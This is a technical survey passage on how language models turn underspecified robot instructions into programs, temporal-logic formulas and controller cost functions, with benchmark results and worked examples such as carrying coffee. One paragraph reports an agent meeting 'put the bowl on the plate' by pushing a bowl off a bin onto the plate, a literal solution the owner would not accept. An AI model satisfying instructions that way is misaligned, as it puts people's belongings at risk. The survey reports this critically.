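The stronger models seem to fill many gaps in instructions well. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the normal instructions and 84.0% with vague ones, which leave out the names or attributes of objects. FLUX 3 Action, a network trained to control robots, dropped from 42.9% to 28.4%. However, each task has one fixed test for success, so the result shows that the model can usually guess what the test's designers had in mind, and it may be harder to guess what a particular household wants.

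Some of AMP1's remaining failures come from conditions missing from the instruction. In one RoboLab task, the robot must pack "the blue object", but the scene contains two. The test accepts only a coffee can, which is too wide for the gripper. In all ten trials the agent packed the other blue object, a tin of meat, and failed to hold the can. Bagherieh and colleagues count this as a defect of the object, but the instruction is also ambiguous. Other tests required a banana to touch the plate itself rather than the bagels already on it, or a drawer to open by an unstated amount.

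The researchers judged that in 44 of the 173 failures with Gemini 4 Argon under normal instructions, the final scene satisfied the instruction and the test was wrong to reject it. That is about a quarter, close to the share in the OpenRUA analysis, although some of the 44 were simple faults in the test. They were assessing their own system, and a stricter judge might have excused fewer failures.

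An agent can learn an unstated condition if someone tells it when it has failed. In a simulated game of mahjong, the robot had to stand a tile at the end of its row, but the instruction did not say that the tile should be the right way up. After one failure and one success, the agent compared the final images, saw that the symbol was upside down in the failed attempt, and added a rule to its notes. After one more round of practice, which also corrected when the gripper opened, its success rate on new layouts had risen from 10% to 100%. In a home, the failure signal would have to come from the owner, who would first have to notice the mistake.

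More capable agents also find more ways to satisfy an instruction, including ways that its author would have ruled out. AMP1 was asked to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was upside down on a bin and too wide to grip. It slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl over the edge onto the plate. This was ingenious and satisfied the instruction, but anyone who owns breakable dishes would have assumed that the robot would not drop the bowl. In two other trials, a bowl rolled off the table. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores rule-following and physical validity separately from reaching the goal, but this helps only if someone has thought to write the relevant rule.

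### Asking for a demonstration

Another system from November 2026, *ACE-CaP-0*, lets the agent request help while it is writing the program. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, writes code, tries it on a real two-armed robot and revises it, with a person resetting the scene at most ten times per task. The final program runs without the agent or human help. Across eight tasks, including uncapping a bottle and packing shoes in a box, these programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials.

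The instruction "Insert the charger" does not specify where to grip the plug, how to turn it or how to approach the socket. When the agent could ask only for written advice, the finished program succeeded in 60% of 30 trials. The success rate was 73.3% when the agent could also ask for videos of a person doing the task by hand, and 86.7% when, instead of videos, it could ask a person to guide the robot's arms through the motion while the system recorded their path. The rate was only 53.3% when the agent received the same advice and recordings at the start instead of on request.

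These comparisons rest on one task and a single development run for each condition. With 30 trials per program, the gap between 73.3% and 86.7% could easily be chance, though the gap between 53.3% and 86.7% probably isn't. A second run under the same condition might have produced a quite different program. The ranking of the three kinds of help is still plausible, since a recording supplies angles and positions that are hard to put into words. The finding about timing needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

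The demonstration in this task mostly fills gaps in know-how, because the charger's owner probably has no opinion about the angle of the grip as long as the plug goes in. It may also carry preferences, since a person who guides the arm gently records a gentle motion. Whatever the agent takes from the demonstration stays in the finished program. New camera images change the positions the program calculates but not its rules, so an owner who wants the robot to push more softly has to get someone to change the code.

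## Goals written in planning languages and temporal logic

A language model that writes a formal goal and lets a planner choose the actions makes fewer guesses than one that writes a program, but it still has to state the goal correctly.

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes a classical planning problem as a set of possible states, a starting state, actions that lead from one state to another, and a set of goal states. A planning language such as PDDL describes the goal states by the facts that must hold when the plan finishes, rather than listing them one by one. The goal on(mug, counter_end) covers every state in which the mug is at the end of the counter, including those in which the coffee has spilled on the floor.

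A plain goal of this kind also ignores the route. Suppose someone tells an office robot, "Go to the kitchen and then the office, and avoid the corridor." The goal at(robot, office) holds at the end of any route to the office, even one that skips the kitchen and goes through the corridor. Expressing the rest of the instruction requires a formula that covers every moment along the way, which can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL).

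### The kitchen, the office and the corridor

LTL treats a robot's behaviour as a sequence of moments. At each moment some basic statements, called atomic propositions, are true and the others are false. This example needs three: k means that the robot is in the kitchen, o that it is in the office, and c that it is in the corridor. Besides "and", "or" and "not", formulas use operators about time:

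- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q ("until"): q is true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

The usual translation of "go to the kitchen and then the office" is F(k and F o). It requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some moment and in the office at that moment or later. But it also allows the robot to visit the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. The formula ((not o) U k) and F o rules that out by requiring the robot to stay out of the office until it reaches the kitchen.

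"Avoid" also has two readings. G(not c) keeps the robot out of the corridor permanently, while (not c) U o keeps it out only until it reaches the office. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) lists both as standard patterns, named "avoid" and "avoid until". The table shows which routes satisfy which formulas for a robot that starts in the lobby and stays in the last place named.

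| Route | F(k and F o) | ((not o) U k) and F o | G(not c) | (not c) U o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Office, kitchen, office | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kitchen, office, corridor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kitchen, corridor, office | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Which version of "then" is right depends on the task. An earlier visit to the office does no harm if the robot is fetching a snack for someone there, but it would bring in dirt if the robot has to wash its wheels in the kitchen before entering. No route can satisfy the stricter formula if the robot starts in the office, because o is true at the first moment, before the robot has reached the kitchen.

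The right way to formalize "avoid" depends on how long the reason for avoiding the corridor lasts. G(not c) never expires, so if the robot's charger is in the corridor, the robot can never charge again. If the speaker mentioned the corridor because its floor is wet, neither formula fits, since the robot should stay out until the floor is dry. The instruction doesn't specify a duration, and each formula sets a different one.

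Even a well-chosen formula depends on what its propositions mean. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) makes a proposition true whenever the robot is within a set distance of any object of a given type. That distance, an unstated default, determines both how close the robot must come to "visit" a chair and how far away it must stay to "avoid" one. Because any chair counts, a robot told to visit "the chair" can satisfy the formula at whichever chair is easiest to reach. If there are two chairs, the formula no longer shows that the instruction was ambiguous, even though nobody has settled which chair was meant.

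### Three ways a translation can fail

When a language model translates an instruction into LTL, three things can go wrong:

- The formula is ill-formed, such as F(k and F), where the second F has nothing to apply to.
- The formula is well-formed but has the wrong meaning, such as F k and F o, which drops the order.
- The formula matches the instruction, but the instruction is incomplete. Perhaps the robot should also close the kitchen door behind it, and the speaker didn't think to mention that.

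An ill-formed formula is mostly a nuisance, since no planner can use it and the robot doesn't move. Formulas that have the wrong meaning or come from incomplete instructions are more dangerous because the robot acts on them.

Even specialists can easily write a formula that doesn't match the instruction. An example from Grigorev and colleagues translates "Heat water, add tea, serve" into F(heat_water) and F(add_tea) and F(serve), which a robot could satisfy by serving first and heating the water last. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) translates "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" into F(red_room and F green_room). A robot can satisfy this formula without touching the box, unless green_room means that the box is in the green room.

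Researchers have several ways to prevent or catch such failures, and each covers only some of them.

| Check | Ill-formed formula | Wrong meaning | Incomplete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the grammar while the model writes | Prevents it | No | No |
| Having the model write code that builds the formula | Prevents it | No | No |
| Comparing the formula with a reference | Catches it | Catches it | Only if the reference contains the extra condition |
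| Searching for a route that satisfies the formula | Catches it | Only if no route exists | No |

### Good grammar and wrong meanings

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. Software by English and colleagues allows only the tokens that the grammar permits next, between one and 20 at each step, so every formula is well-formed. When the model was trained on examples from all three of their data sets, it translated 99.6% of new sentences correctly on average. When English and colleagues left one data set out of the training and tested the model on it, accuracy fell to between 21% and 63%, depending on the data set, even though all the formulas were still grammatical.

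Enforcing the grammar can even make translations less accurate. In *Seeing, Saying, Solving*, Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2025) had the model Gemma 3 translate navigation instructions, with 20 worked examples in its prompt. Every formula was well-formed whether the grammar was enforced or only described in the prompt, but 76.7% were correct with enforcement and 89.7% with the description alone. A likely reason is that enforcement works one token at a time, so it can block the start of a correct answer in slightly different notation, and the model then has to continue with another formula.

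Rabiei and colleagues instead had the model write a short Python program that calls functions such as ltl_and and ltl_eventually. Running the program produces the formula. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. With GPT-4o, this method produced no ill-formed formulas in 45 tasks for a real wheeled robot. All 35 tasks with clear instructions succeeded. The other ten had deliberately vague instructions, such as "It's valentine's day and I have no date. Let's watch a romcom," and three of their formulas had the wrong meaning.

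When the smaller, weaker GPT-4o mini wrote formulas directly, using an older method, 17 of the 45 tasks succeeded, 15 formulas had the wrong meaning and 13 were ill-formed. With the code method, no formula was ill-formed, but 25 had the wrong meaning and only 20 tasks succeeded. In effect, for most of the failures that would have kept the robot from moving, the robot would now do the wrong task instead. GPT-4o gained much more from the code method, going from 32 successes to 42. Part of the gain came from a step in which the model first explains the instruction in words, including whether it implies an order. Without that step, GPT-4o's successes on the 15 tasks about order and timing dropped from 15 to 9.

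To check the meaning of many formulas, researchers compare each one with a reference formula. Two formulas are equivalent if the same sequences of moments satisfy both, and software can check this automatically. In 2026, Schön and colleagues applied this test to recent models, running each of the two large models only once.

| Model | Delivery robot | Mine rover | Unfamiliar nested formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
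| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 88.5% | 96.2% | 73.3% |
| The researchers' small model | 80.0% | 95.4% | 66.3% |

The small model can run on the robot. It picks from fixed options rather than writing text, and software assembles its choices into a formula. The formula is always well-formed, even when none of the available patterns fits the instruction.

An equivalence check compares a translation with a formula known to be correct. It can evaluate a translator in the laboratory, but it can't catch errors when the robot is in use, because no correct formula is available then. The check also treats the reference writer's reading of the instruction as the right one. Schön and colleagues translate "visit street 5, then house 4" as F(street_5 and F house_4). If that formula is the reference, a translator that chose the stricter reading of "then" would be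 marked wrong. In their mine rover test, the commands were a language model's paraphrases of synthetic commands that already had formulas. Commands made this way are unlikely to omit a condition the speaker cares about. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce.

In *T3 Planner*, Li and Zhao (2025) tested AutoTAMP, an earlier system that uses a language model to translate an instruction into a formula and then plans from that formula. Most of AutoTAMP's failures came from translation errors. Li and Zhao's own planner did much better, but it used formulas that people had already checked, so the comparison partly measures the effect of that checking.

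### What ConformalNL2LTL guarantees

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user pick a success rate, such as 95%, and guarantees that a translation will have the correct meaning with at least that probability. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for finding the options that a model can't rule out at a chosen error rate.

The system builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step it asks GPT-4o the same question ten times and keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold, which the researchers set beforehand using 200 tasks with known formulas. If one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, the system repeats the procedure with a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers that both models support. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. The user can also stop the translation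 if none of the options is right, which counts as a failure.

For target success rates of 95%, 97% and 99%, the measured rates were 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. The user had to help at least once in 0%, 2.5% and 4% of tasks, respectively. Without the second model, the user had to help at least once in 30% to 36.5% of tasks.

The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the 200 delivery and transport tasks used to set the threshold, and that the user chooses correctly when asked. When Sundarsingh and colleagues tried other kinds of tasks, such as relaying messages or answering a visitor's question, the success rate at the 99% setting fell to 84.5%. The system asked for help in only 6% of these tasks, though it got more than 15% of them wrong. A robot in a new household could have the same problem, and the number of questions it asked would give the owner little warning.

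In principle, a translation is correct if the plans that satisfy the formula are exactly those that satisfy the instruction, but in practice Sundarsingh and colleagues decided which plans those were. One task tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. The delivery could happen at any time, or it could start only after the robot has reached the street. The researchers acknowledge both readings but chose the first as their reference, so the second counts as an error. A user who meant the second would receive a wrong formula that counts as a success under the guarantee. Sundarsingh and colleagues warn that performance can drop when the person who supplies the calibration tasks and the later user interpret instructions differently.

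A condition the owner forgot to mention doesn't count as an error. If the instruction never said to close the kitchen door, a formula that omits this requirement is a correct translation.

### What a planner can report

Most of the mistakes in the main tests of ConformalNL2LTL were misplaced parentheses. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model produced `F(monument_3 and photo) and G monument_3`. The correct formula is `F(monument_3 and photo and G monument_3)`. In the wrong version, `G` applies from the first moment, so the robot must already be at the monument when it starts.

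Unless the robot happened to start at the monument, no route would satisfy the formula, so a planner would expose this mistake. It would also find no route for a goal that contradicts itself, such as F c and G(not c), or for one that the building makes impossible. If the kitchen's only door opens onto the corridor, a robot outside the kitchen can't satisfy both F k and G(not c). *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman et al., 2013) is about explaining unachievable tasks to users in natural language. Such an explanation lets the speaker respond, perhaps by allowing the robot to use the corridor this once.

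Sometimes the translation makes a goal unachievable. Rabiei and colleagues tested their planner on 150 game maps, each with an ordered list of objectives. On some maps it found no path, because the only way to an early objective led through a later one, which the formula did not allow. The stricter reading of "then" would likewise leave no route in a building where the only way to the kitchen is through the office, while F(k and F o) would still allow one.

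A planner can't detect a missing clause in this way, because leaving out a clause can only add routes. The omission never makes the search fail and often makes it easier. Rabiei and colleagues' planner looks for the optimal route that satisfies the formula, so if "avoid the corridor" gets lost in translation and the corridor is the shortest way, the robot will take it. Similarly, a mistranslated clause goes unnoticed if it makes the formula too loose, though one that makes it too strict may be caught because it leaves no route.

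### Conditions that nobody states

A language model might be able to supply a missing condition that the formula and the planner can't. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 household tasks in a simulated home. The language model chose a one-armed robot's actions one at a time. The study used no temporal logic, but temporal logic could express the safety conditions it tested, such as closing a tap within three steps or cleaning a bowl before putting an apple in it. Each task had an explicit version, in which the instruction stated the conditions, and an implicit version, in which it gave only the task.

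The best of the ten models, o4-mini, succeeded in 28% of attempts at the explicit version and 1.3% at the implicit one. The other nine all scored zero on the implicit version, including OpenAI's gpt5-mini, which succeeded in 24% of attempts at the explicit one.

These figures measure task completion and safety together. An attempt succeeds only if the robot completes every part of the task and violates no condition, so a robot that stands still scores zero. One small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, completed no part of any task in either version. For gpt5-mini, the average share of sub-goals completed also fell, from 38.6% to 21%, so some of its failures on the implicit version may have been unfinished tasks rather than unsafe ones. The share of finished tasks in which the robot violated a condition would be a better measure of safety, but the published scores don't separate unsafe attempts from unfinished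 ones.

The models also could not have fully inferred some of the hidden conditions. A model could use common sense to infer that it should turn off a tap, but not that the limit was three steps. Still, the drop is large and consistent enough to suggest that these models seldom supplied safety conditions reliably on their own. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even with the conditions spelled out, the best model failed in 72% of attempts, partly because it had to search for objects and work with one arm.

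To look for omissions in written plans, Grigorev and colleagues had five small language models write plans for 71 household instructions, then compared each plan with a reference. On average, a plan lacked about ten of the reference's actions, contained seven to ten that the reference did not, and had 14 to 18 ordering errors. Grigorev and colleagues describe the missing actions as preparatory steps and safety checks that people would naturally consider. But the comparison would also count errors in a sensible plan that used different steps, or different words for the same steps. The five models' averages for missing actions all lie between 10.21 and 10.29, although the largest model is six times the size of the smallest. This uniformity suggests that the plans matched almost nothing in the references, in which case the number of missing actions mostly reflects how long the references were.

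The researchers then had Claude check one model's plans, using an LTL translation of the instruction as a guide. Claude could move, remove or add actions. Ordering errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but missing actions fell only from 10.28 to 10.17. Without the formula, the results were almost the same, with 9.8 ordering errors and 10.25 missing actions. The formula was derived from the instruction, so it didn't include steps that the instruction had left out.

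## Cost functions and constraints for an optimising controller

A cost function can rank a quick trip above a slow one and a dry counter above a wet one, which a goal such as on(mug, counter_end) cannot do. This requires numerical weights for speed and dryness. Control engineers traditionally chose such weights by hand, but since 2023 language models have done part of this work.

### A reward in two stages

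Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to specify rewards for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. They reasoned that people usually describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up. A reward can also describe an outcome, whereas a motor command specifies a quantity such as 15 newton-metres of torque at the hip. Their system, Language to Rewards, calls the language model twice and passes the result to a model predictive controller.

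In the first call, the model turns the instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template. One sentence of the template for the four-legged robot gives the height of the torso, with a default of 0.3 metres, about the robot's normal standing height. In another, the model chooses whether the robot should face a compass direction or turn at a certain speed. The model is supposed to include sentences about individual feet only when the task needs them.

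In the second call, the model turns this description into a few lines of code that call functions to set the reward terms. For example, set_torso_targets takes the torso's target height, tilt, heading and speed. The controller then searches for the motion with the highest total reward over a short time horizon.

The prompts give the model no way to report that the instruction lacks a value. Under the first prompt, the model must use its "best judgement" when it is unsure how to fill a blank, and the second prompt has almost the same rule. Under both, it must also assume that the robot can do anything. These rules help to produce code that always runs, but they make the model fill every gap in the instruction with a number or a choice.

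### Who sets the targets and the weights

The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is the action. Each term i covers one quantity, such as the height of the torso. The residual rᵢ measures how far that quantity is from its target ψᵢ, so a torso at height h has the residual h − ψ. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a penalty, which is smallest when the residual is zero. In the experiments, the penalty was the square of the residual. The weight wᵢ sets how much the penalty counts, and the minus sign turns the sum of penalties into a reward.

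The language model chooses the targets, but the paper is less clear about who sets the weights. The main text describes the model as adjusting them. According to the appendix, however, the designers picked default weights that gave the terms about the same magnitude, and the model could switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. None of the functions described in the prompts takes a weight as an argument, so the model apparently had little control over the weights beyond switching terms off.

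The default weights contain judgements that no user made. Torso height has a weight of 1.0 and sideways roll a weight of 0.1. If roll is measured in radians, a torso 10 centimetres too low adds the same penalty as one that leans about 18 degrees to the side. If a user said that staying level mattered more than height, the model could change the target angle but probably not the weight on roll.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the arm. They generated ten rewards for each task and ran the controller 50 times with each reward. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a version of Code as Policies that called ready-made functions. Part of that gap arose because the Code as Policies version had only three movement functions for each robot, which limited what it could do. These figures are now mostly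 of historical interest, since newer models can control an arm without a designer's list of reward terms.

The success tests also contained defaults. "Open the drawer" counted as done only when the drawer was fully open, and "Turn on the faucet" required a quarter turn of the valve, though a person might have wanted only a trickle.

### Terms that nobody asked for

On most tasks, the controller succeeded almost every time once it had a suitable reward, so success depended mostly on the quality of the reward. When Yu and colleagues removed the first stage and had the model write reward code directly from the instruction, the controller often failed to open the drawer. The reward contained a term for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

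The person wanted an open drawer, and a perfect optimiser with that reward would have opened it, so this was not strictly a specification error. The problem is probably that the controller plans only a short way ahead. If the hand starts far from the handle, none of the motions it tries will move the drawer, so they all score the same. Adding a term for the distance between hand and handle makes approaching the handle score better than moving away.

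Such helper terms can have side effects. In a demonstration, a user asked the arm to put an apple in the open drawer. The reward had one term for the palm being near the apple, one for the apple being near the middle of the drawer, and one for the drawer staying open. No term rewarded letting go, and the first one rewarded staying close to the apple. The user then had to add "now release the apple and move hand away", a step most people would take for granted.

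The designers also had to add a term of their own before the system could run on a real arm, because in simulation the controller had found fast, dexterous movements that real hardware could not perform. The new term penalised high hand and joint speeds, discouraged fast object movement and slipping in the grip, and favoured keeping the gripper open until it was near an object. The penalty on hand speed applied above 0.3, presumably in metres per second. Users had not asked for this term, but it would influence how the arm carried out a word like "quickly".

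### Carrying the coffee

A calculation for the mug shows how much the choice of objective matters. Suppose the end of the counter is 0.8 metres away and the arm carries the mug upright in a straight line. It follows a standard smooth profile, the minimum-jerk curve, which starts and ends gently. If the move takes T seconds, the peak acceleration in metres per second squared (m/s²) is

a = 5.77 × 0.8 / T² ≈ 4.62 / T²

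When a mug accelerates sideways at a m/s², the surface of the coffee tilts with a slope of a/9.81, where 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. In a mug with a radius of 4 centimetres, the coffee at the wall rises by 4 × a/9.81 centimetres. If the coffee normally sits 1 centimetre below the rim, it reaches the rim at about 2.45 m/s². This calculation ignores sloshing, so the true limit would be lower.

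The simplest translation of "quickly" is to minimise T. If the arm can accelerate at up to 10 m/s², the best move takes 0.68 seconds and the coffee spills. Adding a hard constraint that a must not exceed 2.45 raises the time to 1.37 seconds. A soft penalty adds the excess to the cost instead:

cost = T + λ × max(0, a − 2.45)²

The weight λ sets how heavily the cost function penalises spilling relative to time. At λ = 0.01, exceeding the acceleration limit by 10 m/s² adds as much to the cost function as one extra second, while at λ = 1 an excess of only 1 m/s² has the same effect.

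| Objective | Duration | Peak acceleration | Rise of the coffee at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise time, arm limit only | 0.68 s | 10 m/s² | 4.1 cm |
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.87 s | 6.1 m/s² | 2.5 cm |
| Soft penalty, λ = 1 | 1.34 s | 2.6 m/s² | 1.05 cm |
| Hard constraint | 1.37 s | 2.45 m/s² | 1.0 cm |

The last column gives the height the coffee would reach in a taller mug. With the small λ, the robot slows down slightly and still spills a lot. With the large λ, the coffee rises half a millimetre above the rim. A larger λ brings the acceleration closer to the limit but never quite down to it, because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a tiny excess adds almost nothing to the penalty and still saves a little time.

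If the penalty is proportional to the excess rather than to its square, any weight above about 0.28 in this example makes the best move stop exactly at the limit, as if the constraint were hard. Whether a soft penalty keeps the coffee in the mug therefore depends on its shape as well as its weight, and an owner is unlikely to have an opinion about either.

Hard constraints also depend on correct numbers. If the coffee sits only half a centimetre below the rim, the acceleration limit falls to 1.23 m/s² and the trip needs 1.94 seconds. A controller still using the old limit would finish in 1.37 seconds and spill the coffee, even though it satisfied its constraint.

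The speed term in Language to Rewards, though meant to protect hardware, would also have kept the owner's counter dry here. To stay within 0.3 metres per second on the same smooth profile, the hand must take five seconds to cover 0.8 metres, and at that pace the coffee barely tilts. The movement would probably be slower than the owner asked for.

### One word, a hard limit and a soft one

The underlying software may determine whether a condition becomes a hard or soft constraint. In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues used the language model Gemma 3 to adjust a model predictive controller for a small laboratory device with two heaters. An operator typed a request, the model proposed new settings, and the operator approved or rejected them.

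One request was to "keep" the first temperature between 38 and 42 degrees and the first heater's output between 20% and 70%. The heater stayed within its range, but the temperature briefly rose above 42 degrees. Although the operator used "keep" for both conditions, the control software treats limits on the heater's output as hard constraints and only penalises temperatures outside the band. Pershing and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits on temperature would need another method.

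Operator approval is weak protection against this kind of error. The proposed settings contained the right numbers, so an operator would notice the problem only if they knew how the software treats each setting.

In the same experiments, the operator made two requests without specifying how to weigh speed against overshoot. When the operator asked for the first temperature to reach its target faster, the model cut a time constant in the controller from 30 seconds to 5. The temperature rose quickly and overshot its target by about three degrees. When the operator then asked for no overshoot, the model raised the time constant to 60 seconds, which eliminated the overshoot but slowed the heating.

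### Constraints that the language model cannot edit

A designer can limit the damage from a badly translated instruction by letting the language model change the cost function but not the safety constraints. *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot et al., 2024) applies this approach to a wheeled robot that moves among people. The designers fixed the constraints against hitting people and obstacles, but GPT-4o-mini could adjust the cost function or write a new one in response to requests like "be smoother" or "follow the closest human".

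Because language models are poor at choosing weights directly, this one rated the importance of each term from 0 to 10, and the system divided each rating by the average rating to get the weight. Each weight therefore depends on all the ratings, which caused some errors. In two of ten trials of "be smoother", the model raised the ratings for gentle acceleration and turning but raised those for staying on the path even more. Suppose all five ratings start at 5, so that every weight is 1. If the two smoothness ratings rise to 7 and the two path ratings to 9, the average rises to 7.4 and the smoothness weights fall to 0.95.

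The researchers then simulated a corridor with pedestrians and ran each of six instructions ten times. The base instruction was to follow a path, and the other five added something to it.

| Added instruction | Average speed | Closest approach to a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 m/s | 0.22 m |
| Drive quickly | 2.56 m/s | 0.19 m |
| Drive carefully | 1.38 m/s | 0.15 m |
| You are in a factory without humans | 2.55 m/s | 0.33 m |
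| You are in a hospital | 1.41 m/s | 0.25 m |
| Try to keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 m/s | 1.16 m |

There were no collisions, even when the instruction wrongly stated that no humans were present. The main advantage of fixed constraints is that a false or misread instruction can change how the robot moves but cannot switch off collision avoidance. The protection still depends on accurate predictions of where people will walk, and the pedestrians were simulated.

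The instruction "Drive carefully" slowed the robot down, but the robot passed slightly closer to people than it did by default. The usual cost function for path following has terms for the path, speed, acceleration and turning, but none for distance from people. The model probably only adjusted the weights of those terms. In that case, it could make the robot drive slowly and smoothly but had no weight that would keep it farther from people.

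The request for 1.5 metres produced an average closest approach of 1.16 metres. The words "try to" can reasonably be read as a soft penalty, so falling short isn't necessarily an error. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues don't state whether they measured this distance from the robot's centre or its edge, and the instruction didn't specify this either. The choice could change the gap between the robot and a person by tens of centimetres.

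### Constraints that the language model writes

Designers can fix in advance only the constraints they can foresee. Some constraints, such as keeping clear of people, apply to almost every task, but others, such as keeping a frying pan level, apply to few. *NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4 to write the cost and hard constraints for each task. One call to GPT-4 splits the instruction into steps, and another turns each step into mathematical expressions for a model predictive controller. The researchers added limits to keep the gripper above the table and bound its speed.

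For the step "move on top of the blue cube avoiding collisions with red and green cubes", the cost is the squared distance between the gripper and a point above the blue cube. The constraints keep the gripper at least a minimum distance from the centres of the other two cubes. The minimum was half the side length of a cube, which allows the gripper's centre to touch a cube's face. The controller enforces exactly this minimum, so a gripper with any width could hit a cube without violating the constraints.

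The researchers compared the full system with a version in which the model wrote only the cost. Each had 50 simulated runs per task.

| Task | Success, cost only | Success, with constraints | Failed by collision, cost only | Failed by collision, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 50% | 92% | 48% | 2% |
| Form an L | 24% | 58% | 66% | 12% |
| Build a pyramid | 32% | 76% | 58% | 2% |
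| Clean a pan | 64% | 62% | 10% | 4% |
| Move a wet sponge | 64% | 68% | 18% | 16% |
| Cook a steak | 0% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

Constraints made the biggest difference when the arm had to work around cubes. In the steak task, a language model supplied a constraint that the user had left out. The instruction was only "cook the steak", and two arms had to lift a pan by its two handles. The model wrote a constraint that kept the grippers a constant distance apart so that the pan would not fall. No run succeeded without constraints, and 70% still failed with them, more often because of a bad plan than a collision.

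Three of ten cube-stacking runs on a real arm ended in collisions, which Ismail and colleagues attribute to errors of about a centimetre in estimated object positions. These are execution errors, but they show that a hard constraint applies only to the controller's model of the scene.

Ismail and colleagues also warn that no part of the system verifies the model's constraints, so safe execution isn't guaranteed. People forget constraints as well. Mower, Yu and colleagues forgot a check on the robot's maximum speed while developing a similar system, described in *Optimal Control Synthesis from Natural Language*, in which the language model writes the cost, the constraints and the equations of motion.

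### Constraints learned from demonstrations

A third approach learns the cost from demonstrations instead of having anyone write it. In *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the language model still splits an instruction into steps but no longer writes any mathematics. Software converts the wording of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network turns this list into weights for a fixed set of cost terms. The network learned this from 20 demonstrations of each of 90 simple steps, such as moving five centimetres to the right of an object.

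The system infers constraints from detours. Once it has learned the cost of a step, it simulates random motions and looks for any with a lower total cost than the demonstrated one. It assumes that these pass through a forbidden region, since the demonstrator would otherwise have taken one of them. This works only if the demonstrator is close to optimal, because a detour made out of habit would look the same as one made to avoid a forbidden region. In these experiments the demonstrator was a computer program in simulation, which avoids that problem but doesn't show how well the method would work with people.

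Success rates were similar to NARRATE's for stacking cubes (88%), the L (60%) and the pyramid (80%). For cleaning the pan, the rate was much higher, at 94% compared with 62% for NARRATE.

The system can also refuse a step whose wording is too different from its examples. The language model then plans again, up to five times, before the system gives up. In one test, the demonstrations covered sideways moves of 4 to 12 centimetres, and a user asked the arm to open a drawer. When asked for 5 centimetres, the arm opened it by 5.8, and when asked for 10, it opened it by 8.9. The system refused a request for 15 centimetres, which may have been physically possible but was outside the demonstrated range.

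This check would not help much with the coffee. Rickenbach and colleagues assume that all steps share the same constraints and differ only in their cost weights. "Carry the mug" would be a familiar step whether the mug was full or empty, and the same constraints would apply in both cases.

### Spacecraft and the word "total"

Spacecraft operators have a similar translation problem, though their requirements are usually more exact than a household request. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) had language models add constraints to a program that plans how one spacecraft moves around another. They tested three written requirements 100 times each.

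A single call to GPT-5.2 succeeded in 95% to 98% of trials when the model had a document defining the variables and existing constraints, and in 0% to 5% without it. In a two-step version, another model first wrote the constraint as mathematics. This version succeeded in 91% to 96% of trials when both steps had the document, but success on one requirement fell to 51% when only the first step had it. The second model then lacked any details that the first had left out of its equations.

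One requirement limited the total change in speed from the engines during the first half of the trip to 2 millimetres per second. The example code printed in the paper limits each manoeuvre to 2 millimetres per second. The first half has about 100 time steps, so a trajectory could satisfy this code while using up to 100 times the permitted total. The same requirement kept the spacecraft behind its target for the first three-quarters of the trip, but the printed code repeatedly checks only the midpoint. These errors may be in the printed example and not in the code that ran. Either way, they are easy to make, and a solver would accept both constraints without reporting an error.

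The same group later built a system that can handle a wider range of constraints. In tests reported in *PLUTO* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 translated 50 requests, and 47 of the resulting trajectories satisfied the request. The model's constraints matched the researchers' own in 45 cases. In one of the five mismatches, the researchers had pictured a "corridor" as a space between flat walls and the model wrote it as a cylinder, but the trajectory still satisfied the request.

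Two of the three failures came from a requirement that the spacecraft remain on either side of a plane. The researchers intended the model to pick one side and keep the spacecraft there, but it tried to allow both, which made the problem much harder to solve. An experienced engineer would probably have recognised that choosing one side was enough.

*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) separates hard safety constraints from softer descriptions of behaviour. A trained network first generates a trajectory that fits the wording of the command. An optimiser then adjusts it to satisfy the constraints, so the wording influences the path without overriding the safety limits.

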